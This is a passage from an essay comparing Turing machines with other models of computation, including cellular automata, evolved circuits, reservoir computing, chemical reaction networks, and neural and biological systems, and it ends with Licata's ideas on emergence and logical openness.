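The moving-boundary rule quickly turns the ring into solid stretches of black (on) and white (off). Reading from left to right, a border where black gives way to white stays still. Where white gives way to black, a checkerboard of alternating cells appears and spreads in both directions. Suppose the ring has one white stretch of 60 cells and one black stretch of 89:

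1. The checkerboard's edges move outwards at one cell per step, the left edge through the white stretch and the right edge through the black.
2. After 60 steps, the left edge has crossed the white stretch and hits the stationary border. The right edge still has 29 black cells to cross.
3. The collision replaces both with a new boundary, which moves right at three cells per step and leaves black cells behind it.
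4. This boundary starts 120 cells behind the checkerboard's right edge, which is still moving at one cell per step. It catches up after another 60 steps, and the whole ring is black.

The edges move at equal speeds, so the one that crosses the shorter stretch arrives first. The ring thus compares two lengths that are far too long to fit within any cell's neighbourhood.

With more stretches, the result of one comparison can feed into another. Suppose a black stretch is followed by 14 white cells, 19 black cells and then more white. Both edges of the checkerboard hit stationary borders, and the two collisions send fast boundaries towards each other. These meet at step 22 and form a new stationary border, ten cells to the right of where the checkerboard began. The 14 white and 19 black cells are now 24 black and 9 white. The position of the new border records how much longer the black stretch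 was, and later collisions use this information.

Crutchfield and colleagues call these boundaries particles. The particles have to move at the right speeds for a rule to work well. In one run, the best rule in generation 16 produced a black–white border that drifted one cell every two steps, so the white stretch could disappear even when it was longer than the black one. Two generations later, the border stood still and the rule scored better.

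A counter is faster than the ring and never wrong. The particle description explains the ring's method, which Mitchell and colleagues say is almost always impossible to work out from the entries in its rule table. A Turing machine that simulated the ring would make the method even harder to see, since its head would visit the cells one after another.

Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested the explanation by using models based on the particles to estimate how well each rule would perform. The estimates closely matched the actual results. The match supports Licata's complaint that proofs of equivalence leave out how the activity was distributed, but it isn't a reason to prefer continuous models, because the particles are as discrete as the cells.

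### Why no rule of this kind is perfect

In 1995 Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no single rule with two states per cell and a fixed neighbourhood gives the right answer on rings of every size. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, give a short proof that also covers rules with a random element. For a rule without randomness and a neighbourhood of seven cells, it goes roughly as follows:

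1. Suppose a perfect rule exists and sometimes changes the number of on cells. For example, it might turn a ring of 9 cells with 5 on into one with 6 on.
2. Cut that ring open, lay 100 copies of it end to end, and close the row into a larger ring with 101 off cells. The new ring has 500 cells on and 501 off, so all its cells should end up off.
3. After one step, every copy has 6 cells on, except that the three cells at each end of the row may differ because the added cells are in their neighbourhoods. At least 594 of the 1,001 cells are therefore on.
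4. A perfect rule must also give the right answer for this new pattern, so it turns all the cells on. But that is the wrong answer for the pattern one step earlier.
5. Similar constructions exclude every other change in the number of on cells. A perfect rule would therefore never change that number, so it could never turn all the cells on.

The proof leaves open whether a rule could be perfect for one particular size. Rules with a random element can come as close to perfect as desired. Fukś showed in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that two simple rules, applied one after the other, always give the right answer. However, Crutchfield and colleagues point out that something has to count the steps and switch every cell to the second rule at the right moment, which for 149 cells is after 75 steps.

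A Turing machine has no such difficulty, because it can keep a running total on its tape. In this case the spatial model is weaker, because each cell has one bit of memory and no part of the ring has access to the whole.

### A circuit that relied on one chip

The cells in these rings all update together, as if they shared a clock. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a real electronic circuit without a clock. He used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software, and limited the circuit to a block of 10 by 10 cells. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A genetic algorithm bred 50 designs at a time for about 5,000 generations, loading each design onto the chip and scoring it by its measured output.

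The task is difficult because logic cells respond within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Thompson's circuit still learned to separate the tones perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, so they must have influenced the rest by some other physical route. The circuit did worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a temperature range of about 10°C.

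A Turing machine that simulated only the wiring diagram would get the circuit's behaviour wrong, because the diagram leaves out the effects of the unconnected cells. An accurate simulation would have to include the physics of that particular piece of silicon. The circuit was more compact but less robust because it used physical effects that designers of digital chips normally suppress so that one design will work on every copy of the chip.

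### Training only the readout

Reservoir computing also makes use of whatever a device happens to do, but it avoids the need to redesign the device. Herbert Jaeger introduced one version in 2001, and Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram introduced another in 2002. As Jaeger and colleagues describe it, an input signal excites a randomly connected network, and a trained readout combines the network's varied responses into the desired output. A common form is

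x(n+1) = tanh(Wx(n) + Vu(n+1)), y(n) = Rx(n),

with these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| u(n) | The input at step n | No |
| x(n) | The values of all the nodes in the reservoir | No, though they change with the input |
| W, V | Random strengths of the connections between nodes and from the input | No |
| R | The weights that combine the nodes into an output | Yes |
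| y(n) | The output | Only through R |

The tanh function keeps each node's value between −1 and 1. It also makes the response nonlinear, so the nodes can react to combinations of inputs as well as to each input separately.

A reservoir with 1,000 nodes can have a million connections in W, but a single output needs only 1,000 weights in R. The user records the nodes' responses to example inputs, then uses ordinary linear regression to find the weights that bring the output closest to the right answers. Because nobody has to adjust W, or even know what it is, materials scientists can replace the network with a physical material that responds nonlinearly.

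The reservoir needs a fading memory, meaning that the effect of each input dies away with time. A simple example is a single quantity that follows x(n+1) = 0.5x(n) + u(n+1). If two copies start at 0 and 1 and then receive the same inputs, the difference between them halves at every step and is below a thousandth after ten. Without fading memory, the reservoir's response would depend on what had happened to it before the run began, and weights that worked in one run could fail in the next.

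Fading memory also limits what a reservoir can do. Unlike a two-state finite automaton, it can't keep track of whether the number of 1s since the start is even or odd, because the answer depends as much on the first input as on the latest. The advantage of reservoirs therefore can't be greater computing power, and the theorems about noise in continuous systems support the same conclusion.

The advantage of a physical device could be higher speed or lower energy use. A digital computer that simulates a fully connected reservoir of 1,000 nodes performs about a million multiplications at every step. A material with a similar response does the equivalent through its ordinary physical behavior. But the device also has to feed in the signal, measure the material and calculate the output, so a fair comparison must include the time and energy these steps take. A Turing-machine description of any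 such device would give the right outputs but leave out its speed and energy use, which are the main reason to build it.

### A theory that starts from physics

Training a readout makes one material useful for one task, but it isn't a method for designing larger systems. Jaeger and colleagues blame the slow progress of unconventional computing on the lack of a common theory. They review many candidates, from cellular automata to theories of the brain as a predictor, and find that none of them unites the field.

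Jaeger and colleagues call their approach "fluent computing". It builds up from whatever someone can measure in a physical system, whereas Turing worked from the top down, starting with a person who reasons with symbols. The researchers summarize their model as describing "the structuring of processes", while the classical models describe the processing of structures.

The adding machine's rules change a structure, the string 1011, one symbol at a time. In the voting ring, the useful parts are themselves processes. A checkerboard that spreads at one cell per step exists only over a period of time, and the computation consists of how such processes begin, meet and end. A theory of this kind would ideally let an engineer work out from a material's measurable behaviour which processes it can support and how to combine them, as the list of particles did for the ring.

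Jaeger and colleagues' approach differs from Turing's in its focus on learning, tolerance of noise and errors, energy efficiency and continuous interaction with an environment, none of which comes naturally to symbolic computing. The difference does not lie in exotic physics. They class standard quantum computers with ordinary digital ones, because quantum algorithms speed up tasks that Turing machines could also do.

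Fluent computing is still a strategy for developing a theory, whereas Turing's 1936 paper gave an exact definition. Other researchers have proposed more specific models. In *Structural Machines as a Mathematical Model of Biological and Chemical Computers*, Burgin and Adamatzky (2025) define an abstract machine that can represent a slime mould computer, and prove that such machines solve some problems more efficiently than Turing machines. This result is about abstract machines, like the result that two tapes are faster than one for recognising palindromes, so it doesn't show that a real slime mould is fast.

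### When does a reservoir compute by itself?

In most reservoir computers, a person or a separate computer reads the reservoir and decides what to do with the result. In July 2026, *Autonomous Physical Computation* proposed a test for whether a physical system computes without such help. Its main example is an oil-like droplet that bounces on a vibrating liquid bath.

Each bounce makes a wave that fades slowly, and the slope of the liquid's surface pushes the droplet sideways at its next bounce. The droplet's past path therefore affects where it goes next. If H(n) is the pattern of waves at bounce n and ψ(n) is the wave from that bounce, then

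H(n+1) = λH(n) + ψ(n), where λ = e^(−1/M).

The number M measures how long the memory lasts. If M is 10, a wave shrinks to 37% of its original height after 10 bounces and to 1% after 46. A detector ten times as sensitive could recover only about 23 more bounces of the path.

In 2016 Stéphane Perrard, Emmanuel Fort and Yves Couder shifted the timing of the bounces by half a cycle, so that the waves pushed the droplet the opposite way. The droplet briefly retraced its complicated path backwards, and its new waves cancelled the old ones. It had written information into the bath, read it and erased it, and the experimenters called the system a "wave-based Turing machine".

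According to *Autonomous Physical Computation*, that name goes too far. The paper separates three levels:

- **Memory.** The system's present state carries traces of its past.
- **Computation.** Much as in Wolpert and Korbel's definition, each group of physical states that stands for an abstract state leads to the correct next group, and it does so reliably despite noise.
- **Autonomous computation.** A state inside the system also selects the next physical operation.

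To express the third level, let y(n) be the part of the system that acts as a readout, and let C be the physical link from the readout to an operation o. The system must then follow

x(n+1) = Fₒ(x(n)), with o = C(y(n)),

where Fₒ is what operation o does to the whole system. The paper calls this closure. The droplet clearly has memory, but the experiment didn't identify a set of groups with reliable transitions between them. The droplet also fails the closure condition, because the experimenters chose when to shift the timing.

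The proposed remedy, which nobody has yet built, is a detector that measures the total energy of the waves. When the energy rose above one threshold, the detector would shift the timing to erase the bath's memory. It would restore the timing when the energy fell below a lower threshold.

Even a controller that alternates between two operations forever satisfies closure, so closure does not measure computing power. It also does not distinguish physical reservoirs from working Turing machines or digital computers, which have it too. In the adding machine, for example, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine does next.

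The result also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A reservoir whose output goes to a laptop fails the test if we consider the reservoir alone. If the laptop uses that output to control the reservoir, the two can pass when we count them as one system. The boundary is less arbitrary in an animal, where the nerves that respond to a signal and the muscles they control are parts of one body.

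## Do cells and brains work like Turing machines?

The argument over whether cells and brains resemble Turing machines involves three separate claims: that a Turing machine could simulate them, that they share its architecture (a fixed control unit that reads from and writes to a separate memory), and that what they do depends on physical timing. The first claim can be true without the second, since a Turing machine can simulate a storm, which has no such architecture.

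The claim about simulation has the widest support. According to Lloyd and Reilly's *Natural Intelligence* (2025), current physics implies that a quantum computer could in principle simulate any system with limited volume and energy. An ordinary Turing machine could do the same calculation, though far more slowly.

It is unclear how much computation simulating a brain would take, because nobody yet knows how much of the brain's chemistry the simulation would have to include. Lloyd and Reilly assume 10¹¹ neurons that fire ten times a second, each with 1,000 synapses (junctions with other neurons) that release 10,000 molecules per firing. That makes about 10¹⁹ molecular events per second. If only the information in the neurons' electrical pulses matters, the figure falls to a few trillion operations per second, over a million times less.

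### Arithmetic with molecules

A chemical reaction network is a finite list of reactions among a fixed set of kinds of molecules, usually in a well-mixed solution. The numbers of certain molecules at the start represent the input, and the number of another kind at the end represents the output. Together, the reactions X₁ → Y and X₂ → Y add the two inputs, so five molecules of X₁ and three of X₂ become eight of Y. The reaction X₁ + X₂ → Y computes the smaller of the two inputs, like the flask in Wolpert and Korbel's example, because it stops when the scarcer input runs out.

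Chen, Doty and Soloveichik (2012), in *Deterministic Function Computation with Chemical Reaction Networks*, combine the two to find a maximum:

| Reaction | Result for five X₁ and three X₂ |
|---|---|
| X₁ → Z₁ + Y | Five Z₁ and five Y |
| X₂ → Z₂ + Y | Three Z₂ and three more Y |
| Z₁ + Z₂ → K | Three K |
| K + Y → nothing | Removes three of the eight Y, leaving five |

Some chemical reaction networks give the right answer whatever order the reactions happen in. But Chen and colleagues proved that networks with this guarantee can compute only functions made, roughly speaking, of finitely many linear pieces. They can double or halve a number, but they can't square it or multiply two inputs.

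Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues (2008) showed in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* that networks can do far more if they are allowed a small chance of error. They start from Minsky's register machine, a finite automaton with a few counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter or subtracts one, and a subtraction jumps to a different instruction if the counter is already at zero. Two counters are enough to match a Turing machine.

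In the simplest chemical version, the number of M molecules is the value of a counter, and a single S molecule marks the current instruction. A subtraction needs two reactions:

- S₁ + M → S₂ subtracts one and goes on.
- S₁ → S₃ makes the jump, and should happen only when no M is left.

No reaction can detect that M is absent, so the jump sometimes happens too early. If the subtraction is 999 times as fast as the jump, this goes wrong one time in a thousand, and a long enough run will almost certainly fail. Soloveichik's group therefore made each subtraction also produce a molecule of an "accuracy" species, A, which slows later jumps. With n molecules of A, the chance of an error at a step is proportional to 1/n². Since

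1/1000² + 1/1001² + 1/1002² + … ≈ 1/1000,

the total risk stays small even over an endless run, and a larger starting supply of A makes it as small as desired.

A chemical network can't simulate a universal Turing machine with zero risk of error. A theorem of Richard Karp and Raymond Miller implies that an algorithm can determine whether a network could ever produce a given kind of molecule. If a network simulated the machine without error and produced a "halt" molecule only when the machine halted, that algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Whether a network will *probably* produce the molecule, however, is undecidable.

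The main drawback is memory, because storing n bits as a count takes up to about 2ⁿ molecules, or about a trillion for forty bits. Soloveichik and colleagues note that over 80% of the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* are expressed at fewer than a hundred copies per cell, and a count below a hundred holds less than seven bits. The design also relies on a single S molecule to keep its place in the program. Chen, Doty and colleagues, in *Rate-independent Computation in Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks* (2023), consider such schemes infeasible at present because one molecule can easily get damaged or lost.

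### Reaction speeds as part of the program

When molecules are plentiful, chemists usually describe them by concentrations that vary smoothly. François Fages and colleagues proved in *Strong Turing Completeness of Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks* (2017) that chemical reaction networks described this way can compute every computable function of real numbers. The proof builds on the equivalence between polynomial differential equations and Turing machines, and adds a way to turn the equations into chemical reactions.

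The equations u′ = −v and v′ = u, which made Shannon's analog machine trace out a cosine and a sine, illustrate the method. A concentration can't be negative, so each variable becomes the difference between two concentrations, such as u = u⁺ − u⁻. Six reactions then implement the equations. In four of them, one species produces another without being used up: v⁺ produces u⁻, v⁻ produces u⁺, u⁺ produces v⁺ and u⁻ produces v⁻. In the other two, u⁺ and u⁻ destroy each other, as do v⁺ and v⁻.

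These networks make no random errors, but their answers are approximate. The remaining error stays below a second quantity that falls towards zero, as in Bournez and colleagues' analog machine.

When the answer is a concentration, it still has to be converted into digits. In *On the Design of an Analog-Dyadic Converter CRN*, Hemery (2026) designed a chemical reaction network that turns a concentration into a series of pulses, one for each binary digit. Given 0.9, which begins 0.11100110 in binary, the network produced 11100101, so the first six digits were right. Hemery leaves open whether a complete reader of arbitrary precision would work. Random variation in the number of molecules also limits precision. With about 1,000 molecules, this variation is typically about 3%, which leaves roughly five reliable bits.

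The computational power of these continuous networks depends on reliable reaction speeds. Calabrese and Doty (2024), in *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal*, explain that if the speeds can vary arbitrarily, the networks can no longer compute even x². The program therefore includes both the list of reactions and their relative speeds, and a temperature change that shifts those speeds could alter the answer.

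Calabrese and Doty restore the lost computing power by adding inhibitors, molecules that block a reaction while they are present. Networks with inhibitors can compute every computable function on whole numbers, whatever the speeds of their reactions. Inhibition is common in gene regulation, but in this model even a trace of an inhibitor must completely stop the reaction it blocks.

All these networks are designs on paper, and the best-studied natural circuits do simpler jobs. The MAPK cascade, the main example in *Biochemical Programs and Analog-Digital Mixed Algorithms in the Cell* (Fages and Le Guludec, 2018), carries signals from a cell's surface to its genes in three stages. Each stage activates the next, and the response gets sharper along the way. In a model by Chi-Ying Huang and James Ferrell (1996), the input has to increase 81-fold to raise the first stage from 10% to 90% of full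 activity, but only about 13-fold for the second stage and about 2.5-fold for the third. Huang and Ferrell confirmed the sharp final response in extracts of frog eggs.

The cascade turns a graded signal into a nearly yes-or-no one. A Turing machine needs this kind of encoding before it can start, but nobody has found a cell that then performs universal computation on counts or concentrations.

### A memory that brains can write and read

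Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that brains need something that works like Turing's tape. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (2021) explains that by a read-write memory they mean storage that is separate from processing and returns information unaltered. They also think the memory is addressable, so the brain can find a particular item when it needs it.

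Their best-known evidence comes from desert ants, which search for food along a winding path and then head straight home, even without landmarks. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its nest is now 50 metres away, and to work out the direction, the ant has to combine both parts of its journey. Its brain must therefore store the first part in a form that allows addition. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, adds that this record must not fade, because if it did, an ant sitting still would sense that it was getting closer to home.

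The western scrub jay, a bird of the crow family, hides thousands of food items. In experiments, jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Jays that hid food and later learned it was perishable avoided it, so they can evidently apply a new fact to an old memory.

Most neuroscientists think that experience is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons. Gallistel objects that no one has explained how connection strengths could encode a distance or a duration in a form that other processes can use. He concludes that brains contain a memory mechanism that neuroscientists haven't discovered. The Brains Blog's *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) reports that he and King favour storage in molecules such as RNA. Gallistel compares neuroscience today to physics before the discovery of radioactivity, when Lord Kelvin insisted that no known source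 of heat could have kept the sun burning for as long as geologists required.

The behaviour of ants and jays is well documented, but the mechanism behind it is a conjecture. Gallistel says that nobody has identified the physical change that stores the information.

Ants may not need it. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, describes a network of 5,151 simulated neurons, designed by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues, that finds the way home using only familiar kinds of parts:

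1. One of 36 neurons fires to show the ant's heading, at a rate that depends on its speed.
2. Each of the 36 is linked to its own column of 100 memory neurons. Every pulse has a 5% chance of switching on any given neuron in the column, and neurons that switch on stay on.
3. At the end of the journey, the number of active neurons in each column shows roughly how far the ant has walked in that direction. Further neurons combine the 36 totals into a single direction.

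On the recorded paths of real ants, the network pointed to the start with an error of about 20 degrees, similar to the ants' own. The network's main weakness is that its columns fill up. An average of 40 neurons are on after 10 pulses but only 64 after 20, so long walks need larger columns.

Mole accepts that the ant has a memory it can write and read. He denies that this requires a new mechanism, though he thinks Gallistel's case is stronger for more complex behaviour. The jays are an obvious example, but rival models exist for them too. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, account for the birds' behaviour with a network that stores associations and can determine a memory's age. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) tested similar models on about 20,000 simulated acts of hiding food at 1,000 sites. A model that reproduces the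 behaviour needn't match the bird's brain, but these models weaken the argument that connection strengths could never explain it.

A memory system can also separate storage from retrieval without a tape. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) proposes that the brain uses one representation to find a memory and another to store its content.

*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016) goes further and says Gallistel and King made a convincing case that the brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can simulate any Turing machine. The ants don't support this, because an ant only needs to keep track of two numbers, its distance east and its distance north. If each can take a thousand values, a finite automaton with a million states is enough. The jays need a much larger memory, but it is still finite, so a larger finite automaton would be enough for them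 too.

### A computer made of RNA

In *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2022), Hessameddin Akhlaghpour proposed an RNA-based system as a candidate for a natural universal computer. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, so it can store information in their order, like the symbols on a tape. A strand of 100 units can hold 200 bits, whereas storing 200 bits as a count of molecules would take about 10⁶⁰ molecules.

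Akhlaghpour's models use combinatory logic, which computes by rewriting strings of symbols and brackets. One of its standard rules turns Kxy into x, where x and y can be any expressions. A handful of such rules are enough to compute every Turing-computable function.

Applying the rule requires finding where the expression y begins and ends, which is difficult if y contains nested brackets. RNA could solve this by folding. Matching stretches of a strand stick together like an opening and a closing bracket, which brings the two ends of an expression side by side. An enzyme could then cut out the whole expression and rejoin the strand. The most plausible of the models needs only cutting and joining at fixed distances from recognisable sequences.

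Cells cut, join and fold RNA, but no one has observed a cell using these operations to run a program of this kind. Akhlaghpour acknowledges that we know of no natural biological system capable of universal computation, though he thinks it reasonable to assume that one exists. His models show that the required chemistry is fairly simple, which makes the idea worth testing but isn't evidence that evolution produced such a system. *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal* (2026) proves that an agent could match a Turing machine by moving among landmarks and using them as its memory, but this isn't evidence that evolution produced such an agent either.

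### The governor of a steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a very different picture of the mind in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example is the governor James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a steady speed.

A programmer might keep a steam engine at a target speed with a loop. The program measures the engine's speed and compares it with the target. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it and starts again. Watt's governor controls the speed mechanically, without these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

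If the engine runs at speed ω, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle follows

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where n depends on the gears, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. With arms half a metre long and a spindle that turns once a second, the arms settle at about 60 degrees. If the engine runs 10% faster, they rise to about 66 degrees.

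In a centrifugal governor, the engine's speed affects the spinning arms while the arms affect the speed, so the governor has no separate stages of input, calculation and output. Van Gelder suggests that cognition may work more like this than like a loop through those stages.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor does contain a representation. The angle of the arms carries information about the speed, and the valve responds to the speed through that angle. One can therefore describe the governor as a simple analog computer that converts a speed into a valve setting. Van Gelder had anticipated this objection and thought "representation" was too crude a word for two quantities that continuously determine each other.

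A Turing machine can solve the governor's equation as accurately as anyone likes, and both sides can agree on that. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) accept that someone can model the governor computationally but deny that the governor itself computes. They also report that a governor built to follow an algorithm would work much worse than Watt's. This can't be true in general, since digital controllers now regulate many engines very well. Whatever its kind, the controller needs to respond quickly enough.

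The governor is a good reason not to assume that every well-controlled system follows a program. It is a weaker guide to cognition as a whole because, unlike a jay, it never has to use information it stored a week earlier. Van Gelder's governor and Gallistel's jays may therefore illustrate different abilities.

### Are nerve signals digital?

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called an axon. A spike either happens or doesn't, so McCulloch and Pitts could treat neurons as logical switches. Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013) that real spikes are not digits.

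To read spikes as a string of 1s and 0s, we have to divide time into slots. Suppose a neuron fires at 10.2, 14.9 and 15.3 milliseconds. Starting at 10 milliseconds, slots of one millisecond give 100011, while slots of two milliseconds give 101 and merge two of the spikes. McCulloch and Pitts avoided this problem by giving all their model neurons a common clock, but the brain has no known clock to set the slots. The effect of spikes on other neurons also depends on their rate and timing, which vary continuously.

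Spike trains don't fit the usual definition of an analog signal either, because an analog signal varies continuously and spikes are separate events. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural processes are computation in a broad sense, but of a distinct kind that needs its own mathematical theory.

The half of their argument about analog signals depends on how we define "analog". Corey Maley, in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2011), defines an analog representation as one in which a physical quantity increases or decreases along with what it represents, whether smoothly or in steps. By this definition, a neuron that fires faster for a brighter light is analog. The half about digital signals doesn't depend on this definition, and it counts against the claim that brains are built like Turing machines. It doesn't count against the claim that a Turing machine can simulate a brain,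 since a program can store the time of every spike as a number.

### How a barn owl measures a delay

Barn owls hunt in the dark by sound, and one of their brain circuits uses the time that spikes take to travel. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by at most about 200 microseconds, and the owl uses this difference to judge the sound's direction.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi recorded from the circuit and reported the results in *Axonal Delay Lines for Time Measurement in the Owl's Brainstem* (1988). Axons carrying signals from one ear enter a small region of the brainstem from above, and those from the other ear enter from below. Spikes arrive later the deeper they travel into the region. The range of delays Carr and Konishi measured is comparable to the range of time differences the owl can hear.

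Neurons in the region respond most strongly when spikes from both ears arrive together. Here is a simplified version with five neurons, in which all times are in microseconds:

| Neuron | Delay from left ear | Delay from right ear | Responds most when the sound reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | The right ear 200 earlier |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | The right ear 100 earlier |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | Both ears together |
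| 4 | 150 | 50 | The left ear 100 earlier |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | The left ear 200 earlier |

The circuit uses the delays to calculate where a sound comes from. If every signal from the right ear took an extra 100 microseconds, a sound from straight ahead would activate neuron 4 most strongly instead of neuron 3, even with the same connections. We could not predict which neuron would respond most strongly from a wiring diagram that left out the delays.

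This is strong evidence that some brain functions depend on physical timing, but it doesn't establish that all do. Small mammals such as gerbils seem to locate sounds with a somewhat different circuit, though it also relies on precisely timed spikes. A Turing machine can calculate everything the owl's circuit does, since a program needs only to add the delays and compare the totals. But the program would have to finish quickly enough for the owl to use the result.

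### Arbib's cooperating brain

Licata cites Michael Arbib, among others, for the claim that Turing machines are compatible with physics. Arbib's account of the brain is closer to Licata's than one would expect from this citation. In *The Metaphorical Brain 2* (1989), Arbib describes the brain as many processes that run at once, competing and cooperating to reach a result without a central controller. He calls this cooperative computation.

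One of Arbib's favourite examples is a frog that sees two flies. A serial program would list the flies, compare them and choose one. In a model by Richard Didday that Arbib often discussed, each active region of the frog's visual map suppresses activity in the others. Usually one region wins and the frog snaps at that fly. If two regions are closely matched, each may suppress the other enough to prevent any response. David Ingle had observed that real frogs shown two flies sometimes snap at neither. Competition explains this more easily than a program that always picks the better target.

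Arbib's textbook discusses neurons and Turing machines in terms of which functions they can compute, so it is consistent with this account. It supports Licata's claim about physics but gives no reason to think that Arbib saw the Turing machine as a description of how the brain is organized.

### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have made a broader case against the comparison with digital computers. Their paper *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025) defends "biological computationalism", the view that brains compute, but in a way that can't be separated from their physical make-up. In a summary for Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they give biological computation three properties:

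- **It is hybrid.** Separate events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry.
- **It is inseparable across scales.** Ion channels, neurons, circuits and the whole brain affect one another, so no line divides the algorithm from the hardware that runs it.
- **It depends on metabolism.** A limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns.

Much of the evidence for the hybrid property is well established. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* explains that the branches of a neuron process signals locally before any spike occurs, and that some neurons communicate through graded voltages without spiking. Neurons can also influence their neighbours through weak electric fields, without a synapse, much as the unwired cells in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit affected the rest of the chip. The brain uses about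 20 watts for all of this processing.

Milinkovic and Aru say that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". They infer that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, better programs on digital hardware may not be enough to produce it. They don't claim that living tissue is necessary, since a machine made of other materials might have the same three properties.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns accepts most of the biology but argues that the contrast with computers is overstated. Digital recordings can reproduce music well because their rounding errors can be smaller than the noise in the original, and the brain is noisy too. A program running on a computer is also a physical arrangement of the hardware, so in that sense its algorithm is the substrate too. Computers differ in that engineers designed them to be easy to rearrange. The blog concedes that energy use is a serious problem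 for digital machines.

A commenter on the blog replies that loading a program doesn't change a computer's circuits, while the brain rewires itself in normal operation. This difference in architecture is real, but it doesn't prevent simulation, because a program can represent changing connections as changing numbers, as most simulations of learning already do.

*Can artificial systems become conscious?* raises another objection, specific to consciousness. It grants that simulated metabolism is physically different from real metabolism, but points out that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology, because the two might still perform a similar function. Milinkovic and Aru would need evidence that consciousness depends on the metabolism itself and not only on what it does for the brain.

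The claim that the brain's scales are inseparable may be the hardest to defend in general. Delays and coinciding spikes are enough to predict which neurons in the owl's brainstem will respond. Ion channels help produce the delays, but once the delays have been measured, the prediction can be made without modeling the channels. If the brain's scales were inseparable everywhere, predictions like this should fail. They may well fail for some circuits, but researchers would have to establish that case by case.

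## Can fixed rules produce new codes and new functions?

The barn owl's distant ancestors lacked the circuit it now uses to process sound, so its lineage must have begun to use a signal it had previously ignored. Licata's objection about new codes concerns changes like this one, rather than how an owl hears a sound with ears and nerve fibres already in place. He holds that organisms and minds develop ways of managing information that no model fixed beforehand contains. If he is right, a Turing machine can't always match their outputs.

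Licata deliberately leaves "code" without a formal definition, but he suggests thinking of codes as constraints on a system's flow of information that can rearrange it to achieve a goal. By that standard, the majority-voting ring of cells already has a code, because its moving boundaries carry information that helps it find the majority. Nobody designed those boundaries, but everything they do follows from a table with 128 rows, so Licata needs a stricter standard. He looks for one in the relation between a system and its surroundings.

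### Levels of logical openness

An organism is thermodynamically open, because matter and energy flow through it. Licata thinks new codes also require logical openness, which comes in levels:

| Level | How the system and its environment interact | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | One can describe all the variables and exchanges as precisely as one likes | Rolling cells of liquid in a heated pan |
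| One | The strength of the interaction depends on the system's internal state | Iron, which responds far more strongly to a magnet once it cools below a critical temperature |
| Two | The form of the interaction depends on the system's own responses | An animal that starts to use a signal it used to ignore |

He adds a general definition, in which a system has openness of level n if at least n constraints characterise it. He states that any description with a fixed number of constraints captures only a small part of such a system, and compares this limit to the theorems of Gödel and Turing. He gives no proof, so the comparison remains an analogy.

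A program can easily reach level two. Suppose a heater turns on when the room falls below 18 degrees. If the room is still cold on three mornings in a row, the heater switches to a new rule and turns on when the outdoor temperature falls below 5 degrees. The form of its interaction has changed in response to its own results. But the program needs only one extra variable to record which rule is in force, and the rule for changing that variable never changes. Licata himself makes the same argument when he says that a broader description of a learning robot and its world accounts for all the robot's new abilities.

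He calls the robot's case computational emergence and contrasts it with intrinsic or "observational" emergence, citing Peter Cariani, Nils Baas and Claus Emmeche. In *On Emergence and Explanation*, Baas and Emmeche (1997) count a property as emergent if an observer finds it in a whole but not in its parts. The emergence is computational if some procedure can derive the property from the parts and their interactions, and observational if none can. For Cariani, a system shows emergence when it departs from the model that had described it until then, so the observer must add something new to the model.

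Both tests depend on the observer. Under the definition in *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), emergence occurs when an agent finds, through observation, a short, predictive large-scale model that it could not have derived from the small-scale rules alone. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, find that emergence depends on the observer's formal knowledge but not on the choice of programming language. If the new information grows fast enough and without limit, the system eventually counts as emergent whatever theory the observer starts with.

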